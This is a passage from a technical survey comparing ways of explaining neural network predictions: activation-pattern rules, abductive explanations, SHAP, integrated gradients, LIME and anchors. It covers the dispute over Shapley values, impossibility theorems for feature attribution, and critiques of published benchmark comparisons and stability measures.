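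Gopinath and colleagues applied the procedure to the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu. They took a second-layer rule for "clear of conflict" and one of the 51,704 recorded inputs that satisfied it. With the distance fixed at 48,608, the other aircraft's direction at −3.14 radians and its heading at −2.83 radians, the speeds of both aircraft were irrelevant. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property they had not known about.

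The finding applies only to those exact values. The speeds might matter at another distance or angle, so we can't conclude that the network generally ignores speed.

A minimal assignment may also keep features that the class doesn't need, because it has to guarantee the whole neuron rule. If x1 can go up to 4 in the small network, x2 = −2 no longer guarantees "A on, B off", because B turns on when x1 exceeds 2. The procedure would then keep x1 fixed, even though the class is still 1 for every x1 from −1 to 4.

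### Anchors and abductive explanations

Other methods look for sufficient conditions on the input without examining the neurons. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, finds rules such as "x1 is between −1 and 2, and x2 is at most −2". It treats the model as a black box and estimates a rule's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy it. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an anchor perfect if its precision is exactly 1. The rule above is perfect, but sampling alone can't establish that.

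Gopinath and colleagues regard their input properties as a kind of anchor, but they find these properties by analysing the neurons and prove that they hold.

Abductive explanations are also proved, but they are about input features only. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define one as a set X of features that is enough for the prediction and from which no feature can be removed. For an input v and a classifier κ, "enough" means:

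for every input x, if xi = vi for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

Each such set can be written as a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the class is c". Unlike a minimal assignment, the rule has to guarantee only the class. It also depends on which inputs count as possible. Suppose that in the small network, x1 ranges from −1 to 2 and x2 from −3 to 1. At (1, −2), fixing x2 is enough to guarantee class 1, but fixing x1 isn't, because (1, 1) gets class 2. The only abductive explanation is therefore x2 = −2.

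| Method | Access needed | Architecture | Baseline or data | Output | Scope | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rule | Hidden neurons | Neural network, usually ReLU | One input or many recorded inputs | Condition on neurons and a claimed output | Region | Proof if a solver succeeds, otherwise measured precision |
| LIME | Outputs | Any | Perturbed samples | Weight for each feature | One input | None |
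| SHAP | Outputs | Any | Baseline or background data | Score for each feature | One input | Exact scores add up to the difference from the baseline output |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Differentiable almost everywhere | Baseline | Score for each feature | One input | Exact scores add up to the difference from the baseline output |
| Anchors | Outputs | Any | Inputs to sample | Condition on features | Region | Estimated precision |
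| Abductive explanation | Full model | Any that a solver can handle | Range of possible inputs | Sufficient feature values | All inputs with those values | Proof |

The guarantees in the last column differ as much as the outputs do. A guarantee that scores add up correctly applies to the explanation's arithmetic, while a proved rule describes how the network behaves on other inputs.

### The dispute over Shapley values

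Marques-Silva and Huang argue that Shapley values are misleading because sufficiency and contribution differ. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) stresses that irrelevance is a demanding condition, since the feature must be missing from every minimal set of features that is sufficient for the prediction. By this definition, x1 is irrelevant in the example above, although its SHAP score is 0.4.

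Their own example is a classifier with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the prediction is 0, and it stays 0 whatever feature 1 is, as long as features 2, 3 and 4 are all 0. Those three features are the only minimal set that guarantees the prediction, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang compute the Shapley values by treating all 16 inputs as equally likely and averaging the output over the features that are not yet fixed. Feature 1, the irrelevant one, gets the largest score, 0.1719, and features 2, 3 and 4 get −0.1198 each.

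Feature 1 gets this score because fixing it at 0 usually raises the average output. With no features fixed, the average is 3/16, because 3 of the 16 inputs have the output 1. All three have feature 1 at 0, so fixing it at 0 raises the average to 3/8. Fixing feature 1 leaves the average unchanged only when features 2, 3 and 4 are already fixed, and this case gets a quarter of the total weight.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. For at least one of the 16 possible inputs, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 61.72% of the functions and ranked first in 1.90%. Across all 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most 10% and ranked first in less than 0.2%.

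One objection is that feature 1 pushes the output towards 1 while the other features push it towards 0, so its score has the opposite sign from theirs. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that feature 1 plays no part in producing the 0 or in changing it. They also found that in 11.65% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one whose score had the same sign.

A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), answers two more objections. The definition of relevance follows one that researchers in logic have used since the 1990s, so it isn't ad hoc. Nor is it too narrow, since a feature that is irrelevant by this definition stays irrelevant if only the sets with the fewest features count as explanations. In the paper's initial experiments, using a baseline instead of an average seemed to make the problem worse.

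A more serious objection is that the classifier does use feature 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 1), changing feature 1 from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values take such inputs into account by design, so they may still measure average contribution correctly, but the example shows that average contribution is a poor guide to what a particular prediction depends on. Some advocates of Shapley values have claimed that they show more than average contribution. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier paper's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. The example refutes that claim if "influence" means being able to change this prediction when the relevant features are fixed.

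Later work keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function v(S), which assigns a value to each set of features S. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the usual choice of v and replaces it with one modelled on voting games, where a coalition either wins or loses. The natural equivalent for a classifier is to set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the class, and to 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, only sets containing all three of features 2, 3 and 4 have the value 1, so those features get 1/3 each and feature 1 gets 0. In the small network, x2 gets 1 and x1 gets 0.

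*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) says that such a function should give a feature a score of zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and that the method should also work for classes that aren't numbers. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that earlier alternatives, including those of Sundararajan and Najmi, also have serious limitations.

With a value function like this, the scores summarize which features appear in sufficient conditions. They no longer divide up y1, so they can't replace ordinary SHAP scores for someone who wants to know what raised a risk estimate. Exact scores for a neural network are also likely to require a lot of computation, since finding v(S) for even one set of features means proving that the set is sufficient or finding a counterexample.

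### What scores can reveal about nearby inputs

People often use scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee better predictions than random guessing. It quotes a study of clinical trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that a score of zero doesn't justify this inference.

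A network with one feature is enough to show why. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two functions:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 1.5 × ReLU(x) − 2.5 × ReLU(x − 0.8)

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, so the only feature gets a score of 1 in both cases. But f is rising at x = 1, while g peaked at 1.2 when x = 0.8 and is now falling. The score doesn't show whether a slightly higher x would raise or lower the output.

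The theorem extends this to any number of features. It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also has two conditions:

- *The baseline*: some of it must lie outside the interval around the input in which the user wants to know the effect of changing the feature. An all-zero baseline usually does.
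- *The models*: the set of models that the user considers possible must be rich enough to contain ones with any behaviour of interest inside the interval and a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks are rich enough.

Suppose a user wants to tell apart two kinds of behaviour inside the interval, such as rising and falling. Under these conditions, however the user decides from the scores, the guaranteed success rates for the two kinds add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves, with 0.5 for each.

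This is a worst-case result, and the networks that training produces could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well each method's scores predicted whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and whether the output varied more with that feature than with 80% of the others. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On some tabular tasks, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

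The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. They calculate that with ten features and a model whose output can't change too quickly, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

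### Do similar limits apply to rules?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to rules, because rules don't divide an output among the inputs. A proved rule guarantees the class of every input in its region. It doesn't show, for example, whether y1 rises or falls with x1, or what happens outside the region.

Günther and colleagues give a test that covers both kinds of explanation. They consider someone who knows that a model belongs to some set of functions and learns the model's prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it leaves this person with a less complex set of possible functions than the prediction alone does. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels.

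By this test, SHAP is not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and neither is an anchor with a precision below 1. A deep enough tree can put each of a finite number of points in its own tiny region, give each one any label, and still give the anchor's class to exactly 98% of the inputs that satisfy the anchor, for example. The anchor therefore doesn't determine the label of any other particular input. An anchor with a precision of 1 is informative because every input that satisfies it must have the claimed class.

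It seems reasonable to extend this to activation rules, though the proofs concern decision trees and rules about input features. A formally verified rule is like a perfect anchor. A rule that has only passed tests may have exceptions, so it guarantees nothing about a new input without further assumptions about the network. Its measured precision still helps estimate how often the rule fails on similar data.

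Günther and colleagues also show how to make explanations informative. If we know the model is simple, such as a shallow tree, even SHAP passes the test with enough sample points. An explanation can also include information about the surrounding inputs, such as a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a given distance. In a ReLU network, the boundaries of the linear region provide similar information. At (1, −2), for example, the weights of 0.5 and −0.5 hold for every input within a distance of 0.71.

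### The same function with different rules

Exact SHAP scores with a fixed baseline and integrated gradients both satisfy implementation invariance: networks that always give the same output get the same scores. Activation rules don't have this property. These two networks each have one input and two hidden neurons:

- Network 1: y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
- Network 2: y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1

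Networks 1 and 2 both compute y = x for every input. With a baseline of 0, SHAP and integrated gradients give x a score equal to its value in both networks. But the rule "first neuron on" implies that y is positive in network 1 and only that y is above −1 in network 2. At x = −0.5, for example, the first neuron is off in network 1 and on in network 2.

Whether this counts against activation rules depends on what they are for. An engineer repairing or monitoring a particular network needs to know what its neurons do, and a method that gave the same answer for both networks would hide that. But when a customer wants to know why a bank's model rejected an application, it would be odd if the reason changed when the bank switched to another network that makes identical decisions.

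Translating a rule into conditions on the input removes part of this problem. The statement "if x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the class is 1" is true of every network that computes the same function as the small one. But a search that starts from the neurons might find a different true statement in each network. The complete set of abductive explanations depends only on the function and the range of possible inputs.

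### Can a person understand a neuron rule?

A rule such as "A on, B off" means nothing to someone who doesn't know what A and B respond to, and rules for real networks can have hundreds of such conditions. Scores at least refer to features that already have names or to pixels that a heat map can display. Gopinath and colleagues accept that a rule is useful as an explanation only if people can understand it, and offer several ways to translate rules.

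Minimal assignments are one of these, and the boxes fitted inside the ACAS Xu regions are another. Each box's bounds make the sum of its ranges as large as possible, but the box still leaves out part of the region. For example, the wedge covered by "A on, B off" has diagonal edges, so no single box can fill it.

For handwritten digits, Gopinath and colleagues turned the boxes into pictures, because a list of 784 pixel ranges would be no easier to read than the rule. They made one image by setting every pixel to its lowest value in the box, and others by using the highest, average or random values in between. If the rule has been proved, the network is guaranteed to give these images the same label, even though they weren't in the training data. In one case, they built a box around a 1 that the network had mistaken for a 2. The box yielded many more images that the network mislabeled in the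 same way, which developers could study or use for retraining.

Such pictures show what kind of image satisfies a rule, but the viewer has to guess what the images have in common. Gopinath and colleagues don't report testing whether the digit pictures helped people understand or predict the network's behaviour.

Concept labels are meant to replace that guess with a name. In probing, researchers train a simple model to predict a recognizable concept, such as whether an animal has stripes, from a layer's activations. Gopinath and colleagues describe their tool *Prophecy* as similar to probing, and users can choose what its rules should predict. If a pattern of neurons correlates with stripes, a rule that includes the pattern becomes easier to describe.

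But the label may not describe what the network uses. A layer can contain information about stripes that later layers ignore, or the pattern may respond to something else that usually occurs with stripes. Gopinath and colleagues note that probing needs a separate step, such as changing the activations, to show that the concept affects the output. A proved activation rule already guarantees the output, but the proof covers only the neurons' states and doesn't show that their label is correct.

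## What did studies that tested both kinds find?

In most experiments that compare activation patterns with LIME or integrated gradients, researchers first turn the pattern into a score for each input feature, so that both methods produce the same kind of explanation. These experiments therefore don't test activation rules. The pattern-based scores did better in many of the comparisons, but some of the tests measured exactly what the winning method was designed to do.

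Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox's local linear models with LIME. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) recovered the same kind of model from a network's outputs alone and added integrated gradients to the comparison. Lim and colleagues tested their pathwise method, which uses only some of the neurons that are on. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) started from rules but converted them into highlighted parts of the input before comparing them with other methods.

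| Study | What came from the activation pattern | Rivals | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Weights of the local linear model | LIME | Ten hidden neurons, pictures of clothing |
| Cong and colleagues | The same kind of weights, recovered from outputs | LIME, integrated gradients, three other gradient-type methods | 484 hidden neurons, clothing and digits |
| Lim and colleagues | Scores from a path of on neurons | Integrated gradients and five other gradient-type methods | VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a small image network |
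| Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues | Masks built from activation rules | Four methods for explaining graph networks | Three-layer graph networks |

None of these studies tested SHAP. Gopinath and colleagues, who proved some of their activation rules, contrast rules with attribution methods but report no experiment comparing the two.

### Do the explanations match the network near the input?

A surrogate model should at least give the same output as the network for the input it explains. Chu and colleagues checked this on two small networks, one that tells ankle boots from bags and one that tells coats from pullovers. LIME was too slow to explain all the test images within 24 hours, so they used 600 images for each network.

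OpenBox's local linear models matched the network's probability exactly for every image. LIME's surrogates were somewhat off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some of their predicted probabilities fell below 0 or above 1.

OpenBox was almost certain to pass this test, because its local model is the network itself, restricted to one linear region. The result for LIME is more informative, because a surrogate that gets the output wrong at the input being explained is probably unreliable for nearby inputs too. But LIME also had a harder task, because it fitted a linear model to probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1, while OpenBox works with the class scores before the softmax. If the difference between two class scores rises from 8 to 10, the probability rises only from 0.9997 to 0.99995, so a linear model fitted to probabilities will show almost no effect.

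Cong and colleagues removed this disadvantage for two modified versions of LIME and used a stricter measure. They calculated the distance between an explanation's weights and those of the true local linear model by adding up the absolute differences over all features, so a smaller distance is better. They used OpenBox to get the true weights.

Their own method, OpenAPI, is meant for networks that a company runs behind an online service, where users can submit inputs and see probabilities but not the neurons. It relies on the fact that the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities equals the difference between the two class scores, which is linear within a region. For an input with d features, OpenAPI works like this:

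1. Draw d + 1 random points from a cube around the input and get the network's probabilities for them.
2. Write one equation for each point and one for the input itself. This gives d + 2 equations for d + 1 unknowns, namely the d weights and the constant.
3. If no solution satisfies all the equations, some of the points lie in another region. Halve the size of the cube and start again.
4. If a solution exists, it is the local linear model, except in coincidences that have a probability of zero.

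The method uses the spare equation to check whether it has mixed points from two regions. We can illustrate this with the small network from earlier sections, using y1 directly and hand-picked points instead of random ones. At the input (1, −2), y1 is 1.5. Raising x1 by 2 gives 2.3, and raising x2 by 2 gives 0.3. These three values imply weights of 0.4 and −0.6 and a constant of −0.1, which predict 0.7 for a fourth point, (−1, −2). The network's output there is 0.5, so the method must try a smaller cube. With steps of 1 instead of 2, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5 and the constant is 0. These correctly predict 1.0 for the new fourth point, (0, −2), and the weights match those of the true local linear model.

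Cong and colleagues tested this on networks that classify clothing or handwritten digits and have 484 hidden neurons. OpenAPI came closest to the true weights on both datasets. It needed an average of 10.3 attempts per image for clothing and 10.8 for digits. Each attempt used 785 new points, so each explanation took about 8,000 runs of the network.

The modified versions of LIME fitted a linear model to the same log ratios, using samples within a small fixed distance. The version with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, did badly, and at very small distances its linear model became almost constant. The version with ordinary regression did much better, so much of the error came from the penalty rather than from fitting nearby samples. The test did not include standard LIME or integrated gradients.

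No fixed distance worked for every image. ZOO, one of the fixed-distance methods, estimates each slope by moving one feature slightly up and down. With moves of 0.0001, on pixels ranging from 0 to 1, its samples still crossed into another region for 0.5% of clothing images and 1% of digits. Far smaller moves made all the fixed-distance methods less accurate, because the changes in output were close to the computer's rounding error.

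### Are the true local weights the right target?

Treating the local weights as the correct explanation favours OpenAPI, which was designed to find them, while LIME is meant to describe a wider neighbourhood.

OpenAPI starts with a cube size of 1 and halves it after each failed attempt, so if it succeeds on the tenth attempt, the size is about 0.002. Neighbouring shades of grey in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart. The weights that OpenAPI recovers may therefore hold only for changes too small for such a file to record, at least if all the pixels change at once. A single pixel can often change by more before any neuron switches on or off.

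The experiment shows that anyone who can query a ReLU network and read precise probabilities can recover its exact local behaviour without seeing its neurons. It doesn't show that LIME is worse at predicting the effects of realistic changes. Testing that would require predicting the effects of changes of different sizes and comparing the predictions with the network's outputs. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues came closer to this, and in them LIME did well only on some tabular data.

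### Do similar inputs get similar explanations?

Chu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each image's explanation and that of its nearest neighbour. This similarity is 1 when the two lists of weights are proportional. For OpenBox, it was 1 for about half of the images, because an image and its neighbour often lay in the same region. LIME's similarities were much lower.

How often neighbours get identical explanations depends on the network. The boots-and-bags network used only 78 activation patterns and the coats-and-pullovers network only 23, so neighbours had a good chance of sharing one. The credit network described earlier had almost one local linear model per record, so identical explanations would be rare there.

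The paper says LIME's similarity was lower for every image, but the graphs can't show this. They sort the two methods' results separately, so the same position on the two curves can represent different images. The graphs do support the weaker claim that LIME's similarities were lower overall.

Cong and colleagues repeated the test on their larger networks. OpenAPI again had the highest similarities, and integrated gradients was more consistent than plain gradients or gradient times input. But part of OpenAPI's advantage comes from reporting the weights themselves, which are identical for two images in the same region. Gradient times input multiplies these weights by each image's pixel values, so its scores should differ, because the pixels contribute different amounts to the two outputs.

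### What happens when the important pixels change?

Another common test changes the highest-scoring features and measures how much the network's output changes. If the scores are right, the output should change a lot. The test doesn't require true weights, so it can compare methods that define importance differently.

Chu and colleagues turned the pixels that each method weighted most highly black. For the same number of pixels, blacking out OpenBox's pixels changed the probability more on average than blacking out LIME's, and also changed more predicted labels. The gap was larger for boots and bags, where most probabilities were very close to 0 or 1. Chu and colleagues conclude that LIME had little information to use there, so the flat probabilities seem to have affected this test too.

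Cong and colleagues changed up to 200 of the 784 pixels, starting with those whose scores were largest in absolute value. They turned pixels with positive scores black and those with negative scores white. OpenAPI usually had the largest effect. Gradient times input did better than integrated gradients, and LIME did worse than most of the gradient methods. Saliency maps, which show the absolute value of the gradient, came last.

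The replacement colours may have influenced this ranking, because the test suits methods that report signed weights. If a black background pixel has a large negative weight, turning it white would lower the class score a lot, and OpenAPI ranks it highly. But gradient times input scores it zero because its value is zero, as does integrated gradients with a black baseline. Saliency maps have no negative scores, so for them the test only turned pixels black, even where white would have had more effect.

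Lim and colleagues used two measures called insertion and deletion. Insertion starts with a blank image and adds pixels in order of importance, while deletion starts with the full image and removes them in the same order. The score for each is the area under the curve of the network's performance against the share of pixels added or removed. A good explanation should have a high insertion score, because the network recognizes the object after only a few pixels are added, and a low deletion score, because it stops recognizing the object after only a few are removed.

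They tested a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 network on ten classes of ImageNet photos, and a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos. Each cell gives the insertion score followed by the deletion score:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.822 / 0.255 | 0.580 / 0.210 | 0.518 / 0.198 |
| Gradient times input | 0.883 / 0.215 | 0.689 / 0.180 | 0.742 / 0.142 |
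| Integrated gradients | 0.926 / 0.176 | 0.713 / 0.172 | 0.790 / 0.148 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.924 / 0.168 | 0.704 / 0.181 | 0.772 / 0.163 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.920 / 0.275 | 0.732 / 0.225 | 0.677 / 0.386 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.928 / 0.438 | 0.762 / 0.246 | 0.683 / 0.396 |
| Pathwise method | 0.936 / 0.179 | 0.805 / 0.179 | 0.833 / 0.239 |

The pathwise method had the best insertion score on all three networks but never the best deletion score. On the CIFAR-10 network, it was fifth of seven on deletion.

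The pathwise method leads Guided Grad-CAM by only 0.008 on VGG-16, and the paper gives no margin of error. Its leads on the other two networks are about 0.04. Lim and colleagues tried many combinations of the method's settings for the number of layers in a path and the number of neurons per layer. The scores varied with both settings, so some of the advantage may come from having more options to choose from.

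Saliency and gradient times input both come from the full local linear model, so the table also shows how well the full activation pattern does. Integrated gradients beat gradient times input on insertion for all three networks, and on deletion for two of them. So an explanation can match the local linear model exactly and still do worse on these tests than one that averages over many regions or leaves out some of the neurons. Cong and colleagues found that gradient times input did better than integrated gradients, though they used different networks and replacement pixels.

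### Rules for graph networks

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each layer of their networks computes 20 numbers for every node by combining the numbers of that node and its neighbours and applying ReLU. After three layers, a node's numbers can depend on everything up to three steps away.

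Their method, INSIDE-GNN, looks for sets of these numbers that tend to be on together when the network gives a particular answer. One rule might be that a graph belongs to class 1 if at least one of its nodes has numbers 3, 6 and 7 all on. The rules never require a number to be off, and the method doesn't prove them.

The search starts with a simple statistical model of how often each number is on and how many are on at each node. It then looks for the rule that is least expected under this model and more typical of one class than the other, with a penalty for length. It adds each rule it finds to the model, so that the next one has to provide new information. The researchers kept at most ten rules per layer and class.

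They tested the rules on six datasets. One, BA2, is artificial, and each of its graphs contains either a ring of five nodes or a "house" (a square with a triangle on top). The other five consist of molecules or proteins.

In one test, the researchers counted how many nodes in each graph satisfied each rule and trained a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these counts. The tree agreed with the network on 86% to 98% of test graphs, depending on the dataset. Some of this agreement is easy to get. In the BBBP dataset, for example, the tree reached 89%, but always answering "positive" might reach about 76%, because about that share of the molecules are in the positive class.

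At least one rule also had a clear meaning. It requires six numbers to be on, and 474 house graphs and 16 ring graphs satisfied it, a precision of about 97%. The nodes that satisfied it usually had two neighbours, one of them in a triangle, but were not in a triangle themselves, which describes a bottom corner of the house.

To compare the rules with other explanations, the researchers turned them into masks, which mark the part of a graph that is supposed to matter. They tried four kinds:

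- *Node*: the nodes that satisfy the rule, and the edges attached to them.
- *Ego*: everything within a certain number of steps of those nodes, equal to the number of the layer the rule comes from.
- *Decay*: a weight for each edge that gets smaller with distance from those nodes.
- *Top k*: the five or ten edges with the highest decay weights.

Fidelity measures how much the prediction changes when the masked part is removed from the graph, so higher is better. Infidelity measures how much it changes when only the masked part is kept, so lower is better. Sparsity is the share of the graph outside the mask. It matters because a mask that covers the whole graph would have high fidelity and zero infidelity.

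The main baseline was GNNExplainer, which learns a weight for each edge so that the model's prediction on the weighted graph stays the same as on the original. The others were PGExplainer, which trains a separate model to produce such weights; PGM-Explainer, which fits a probabilistic model to the effects of changing nodes; and a gradient-based method.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report that INSIDE-GNN's fidelity was on average about 200% higher than that of the best rival. This table shows the share of predictions that changed with masks of five edges:

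| Dataset | INSIDE-GNN, mask removed | GNNExplainer, mask removed | INSIDE-GNN, only mask kept | GNNExplainer, only mask kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 91.7% | 46.1% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Aids | 5.8% | 1.8% | 80.6% | 5.7% |
| BBBP | 26.0% | 7.9% | 57.4% | 17.9% |
| Mutagen | 62.9% | 30.5% | 46.0% | 35.4% |
| DD | 42.1% | 2.7% | 34.0% | 49.8% |
| Proteins | 8.6% | 5.3% | 35.5% | 59.9% |

INSIDE-GNN had the higher fidelity on all six datasets. It also beat PGExplainer and the gradient method at this size. On Proteins, PGM-Explainer changed more predictions (20.7%) but used larger masks.

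But for each kind of mask, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues picked the rule whose mask gave the highest fidelity, then reported that fidelity. GNNExplainer looks for a part of the graph that is enough to keep the prediction, so it doesn't aim for fidelity. Infidelity is closer to what it is designed for, and on that measure GNNExplainer did better than INSIDE-GNN on three of the six datasets, tied on one and did worse on two. The researchers attribute their weaker results on infidelity to using a single rule per mask and suggest combining several.

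Some of the other figures are weak evidence about the rules. On BA2, keeping only the node, ego or decay mask changed no predictions, but these masks covered about 99% of the graph, so this was almost the same as keeping the whole graph.

Before the researchers cut them down to a few edges, GNNExplainer's masks had a sparsity of almost exactly 0.5 on five of the six datasets, which suggests that many edges had weights near one half. With such a mask, the masked part and the remainder would both resemble a fainter copy of the whole graph. This could explain why removing the masked part and keeping only the masked part each changed about 1% of predictions on the Aids dataset.

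Finding the rules took between three minutes and 59 hours per network but only has to be done once. Each explanation then took less than a tenth of a second, compared with about five seconds for PGM-Explainer.

### How far can these tests be trusted?

Removing pixels or edges may change the output only because, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned, the altered input looks unlike the training data. The graph experiments show signs of this. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that removing edges can't turn a ring into a house. Yet when they removed INSIDE-GNN's five edges from the ring graphs, the network's prediction changed to "house" for 84% of them. The altered graphs contained neither shape, so they belonged to neither class. The edges did affect the network's output, but its output for such a graph is weak evidence of how it recognizes houses.

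The infidelity scores on Aids look even less reliable. INSIDE-GNN, the gradient method, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer all got exactly 80.6% with small masks, although they choose parts of the graph in quite different ways. They probably tied because the network classifies nearly every small fragment as negative, whichever part of the molecule it comes from, and about 80% of the molecules in this dataset are in the positive class. The same four methods also tied on DD and on Proteins, so INSIDE-GNN's lead over GNNExplainer on those datasets may not mean much.

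Comparing masks of equal sparsity doesn't make the test fair either. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that removing half of the edges might not affect the prediction for a node with many neighbours but could change it completely for a node with few. An average over many inputs hides this difference.

The measures also rank methods differently. On VGG-16, Guided Grad-CAM ranked second of seven on insertion and last on deletion. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues found that tests based on altering inputs rank explanations inconsistently. One proposed remedy is to retrain the network on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it, but this produces a different network from the one the explanation was about.

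Sanity checks alter the network instead of its inputs. Replacing some of a trained network's weights with random numbers should change an explanation of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that for some methods that modify the backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, explanations barely change when the weights in the higher layers are randomized. Guided backpropagation is one of these methods. In the experiments of Lim and colleagues, it scored nearly as well as integrated gradients on insertion for VGG-16 and better for ResNet-18, so a good insertion score doesn't show that a method would pass a sanity check.

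Debugging tests plant a known fault in the network and check whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo and colleagues trained an image network to tell birds from dogs, but put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had learned to use the background.

A good explanation should therefore highlight the background. The researchers compared each method's heat maps with two ideal maps. One gives all the importance to the background, evenly. The other weights the background by the scores the method itself gives it when no animal is present. The similarity measure is 1 for identical images and was close to 0 for random scores:

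| Method | Even background | Weighted background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |

This test also compares activation patterns with other methods indirectly, and it includes SHAP. The network uses ReLU, so the gradient again represents the full activation pattern, though the heat maps show only absolute values. The gradient did about as well as the other methods, and the ranking depends on which ideal map is used. All four methods revealed the planted fault.

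The heat maps gave little sign that training images were mislabelled. The researchers trained a network with 10% of the labels flipped, then compared its heat maps for the mislabelled images with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested.

Users may also fail to act on a fault that an explanation reveals. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see its wrong predictions.

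## How much does each explanation change with the input or the settings?

An explanation can change because the input changed slightly, the method drew a new random sample, or the user chose another setting, such as a different baseline. Stability studies sometimes mix these causes, although they have different remedies. For example, drawing more samples makes LIME's scores vary less from run to run but doesn't help anyone choose a baseline.

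### Measures of stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a local Lipschitz estimate to measure the effect of small changes in the input. If E(x) is the list of scores for an input x, the estimate is:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖E(x) − E(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖ over all inputs z within a distance ε of x

The double bars stand for straight-line length. A value of 5 means that for some nearby input, the scores moved five times as far as the input did. A program has to search for the worst nearby input and may miss it, so the true value can be higher. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare x only with nearby examples from the test set.

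Maximum sensitivity leaves out the division. The software library attribench, which is for testing attribution methods, computes this measure by adding a little random noise to the input several times and taking the largest value of ‖E(x) − E(z)‖.

Both measures depend on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten makes both measures ten times as large. The attribench library rescales the scores before comparing them, while Quantus does so only if the user asks. beexai divides by the size of the noise, as the local Lipschitz estimate does, and multiplies the result by 100. By default, Quantus uses 200 noisy inputs and Captum only 10, and the maximum over more inputs tends to be higher. It therefore makes little sense to compare sensitivity values from different libraries.

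### What happens at a region boundary

In the small network from earlier sections, take the inputs (1, −1.1) and (1, −0.9), which are 0.2 apart. Neuron B is off at the first and on at the second, while the other neurons keep their states. The output y1 falls only from 1.05 to 0.93, but some of the explanations change much more. Each cell gives the value for x1 and then for x2:

| Explanation | At (1, −1.1) | At (1, −0.9) |
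|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.3 and −0.7 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.55 | 0.3 and 0.63 |
| SHAP from (0, 0) | 0.4 and 0.65 | 0.39 and 0.54 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | 0.41 and −0.59 | 0.39 and −0.61 |
| Rule "A on, B off" | applies | doesn't apply |
| Rule "C on" | applies | applies |

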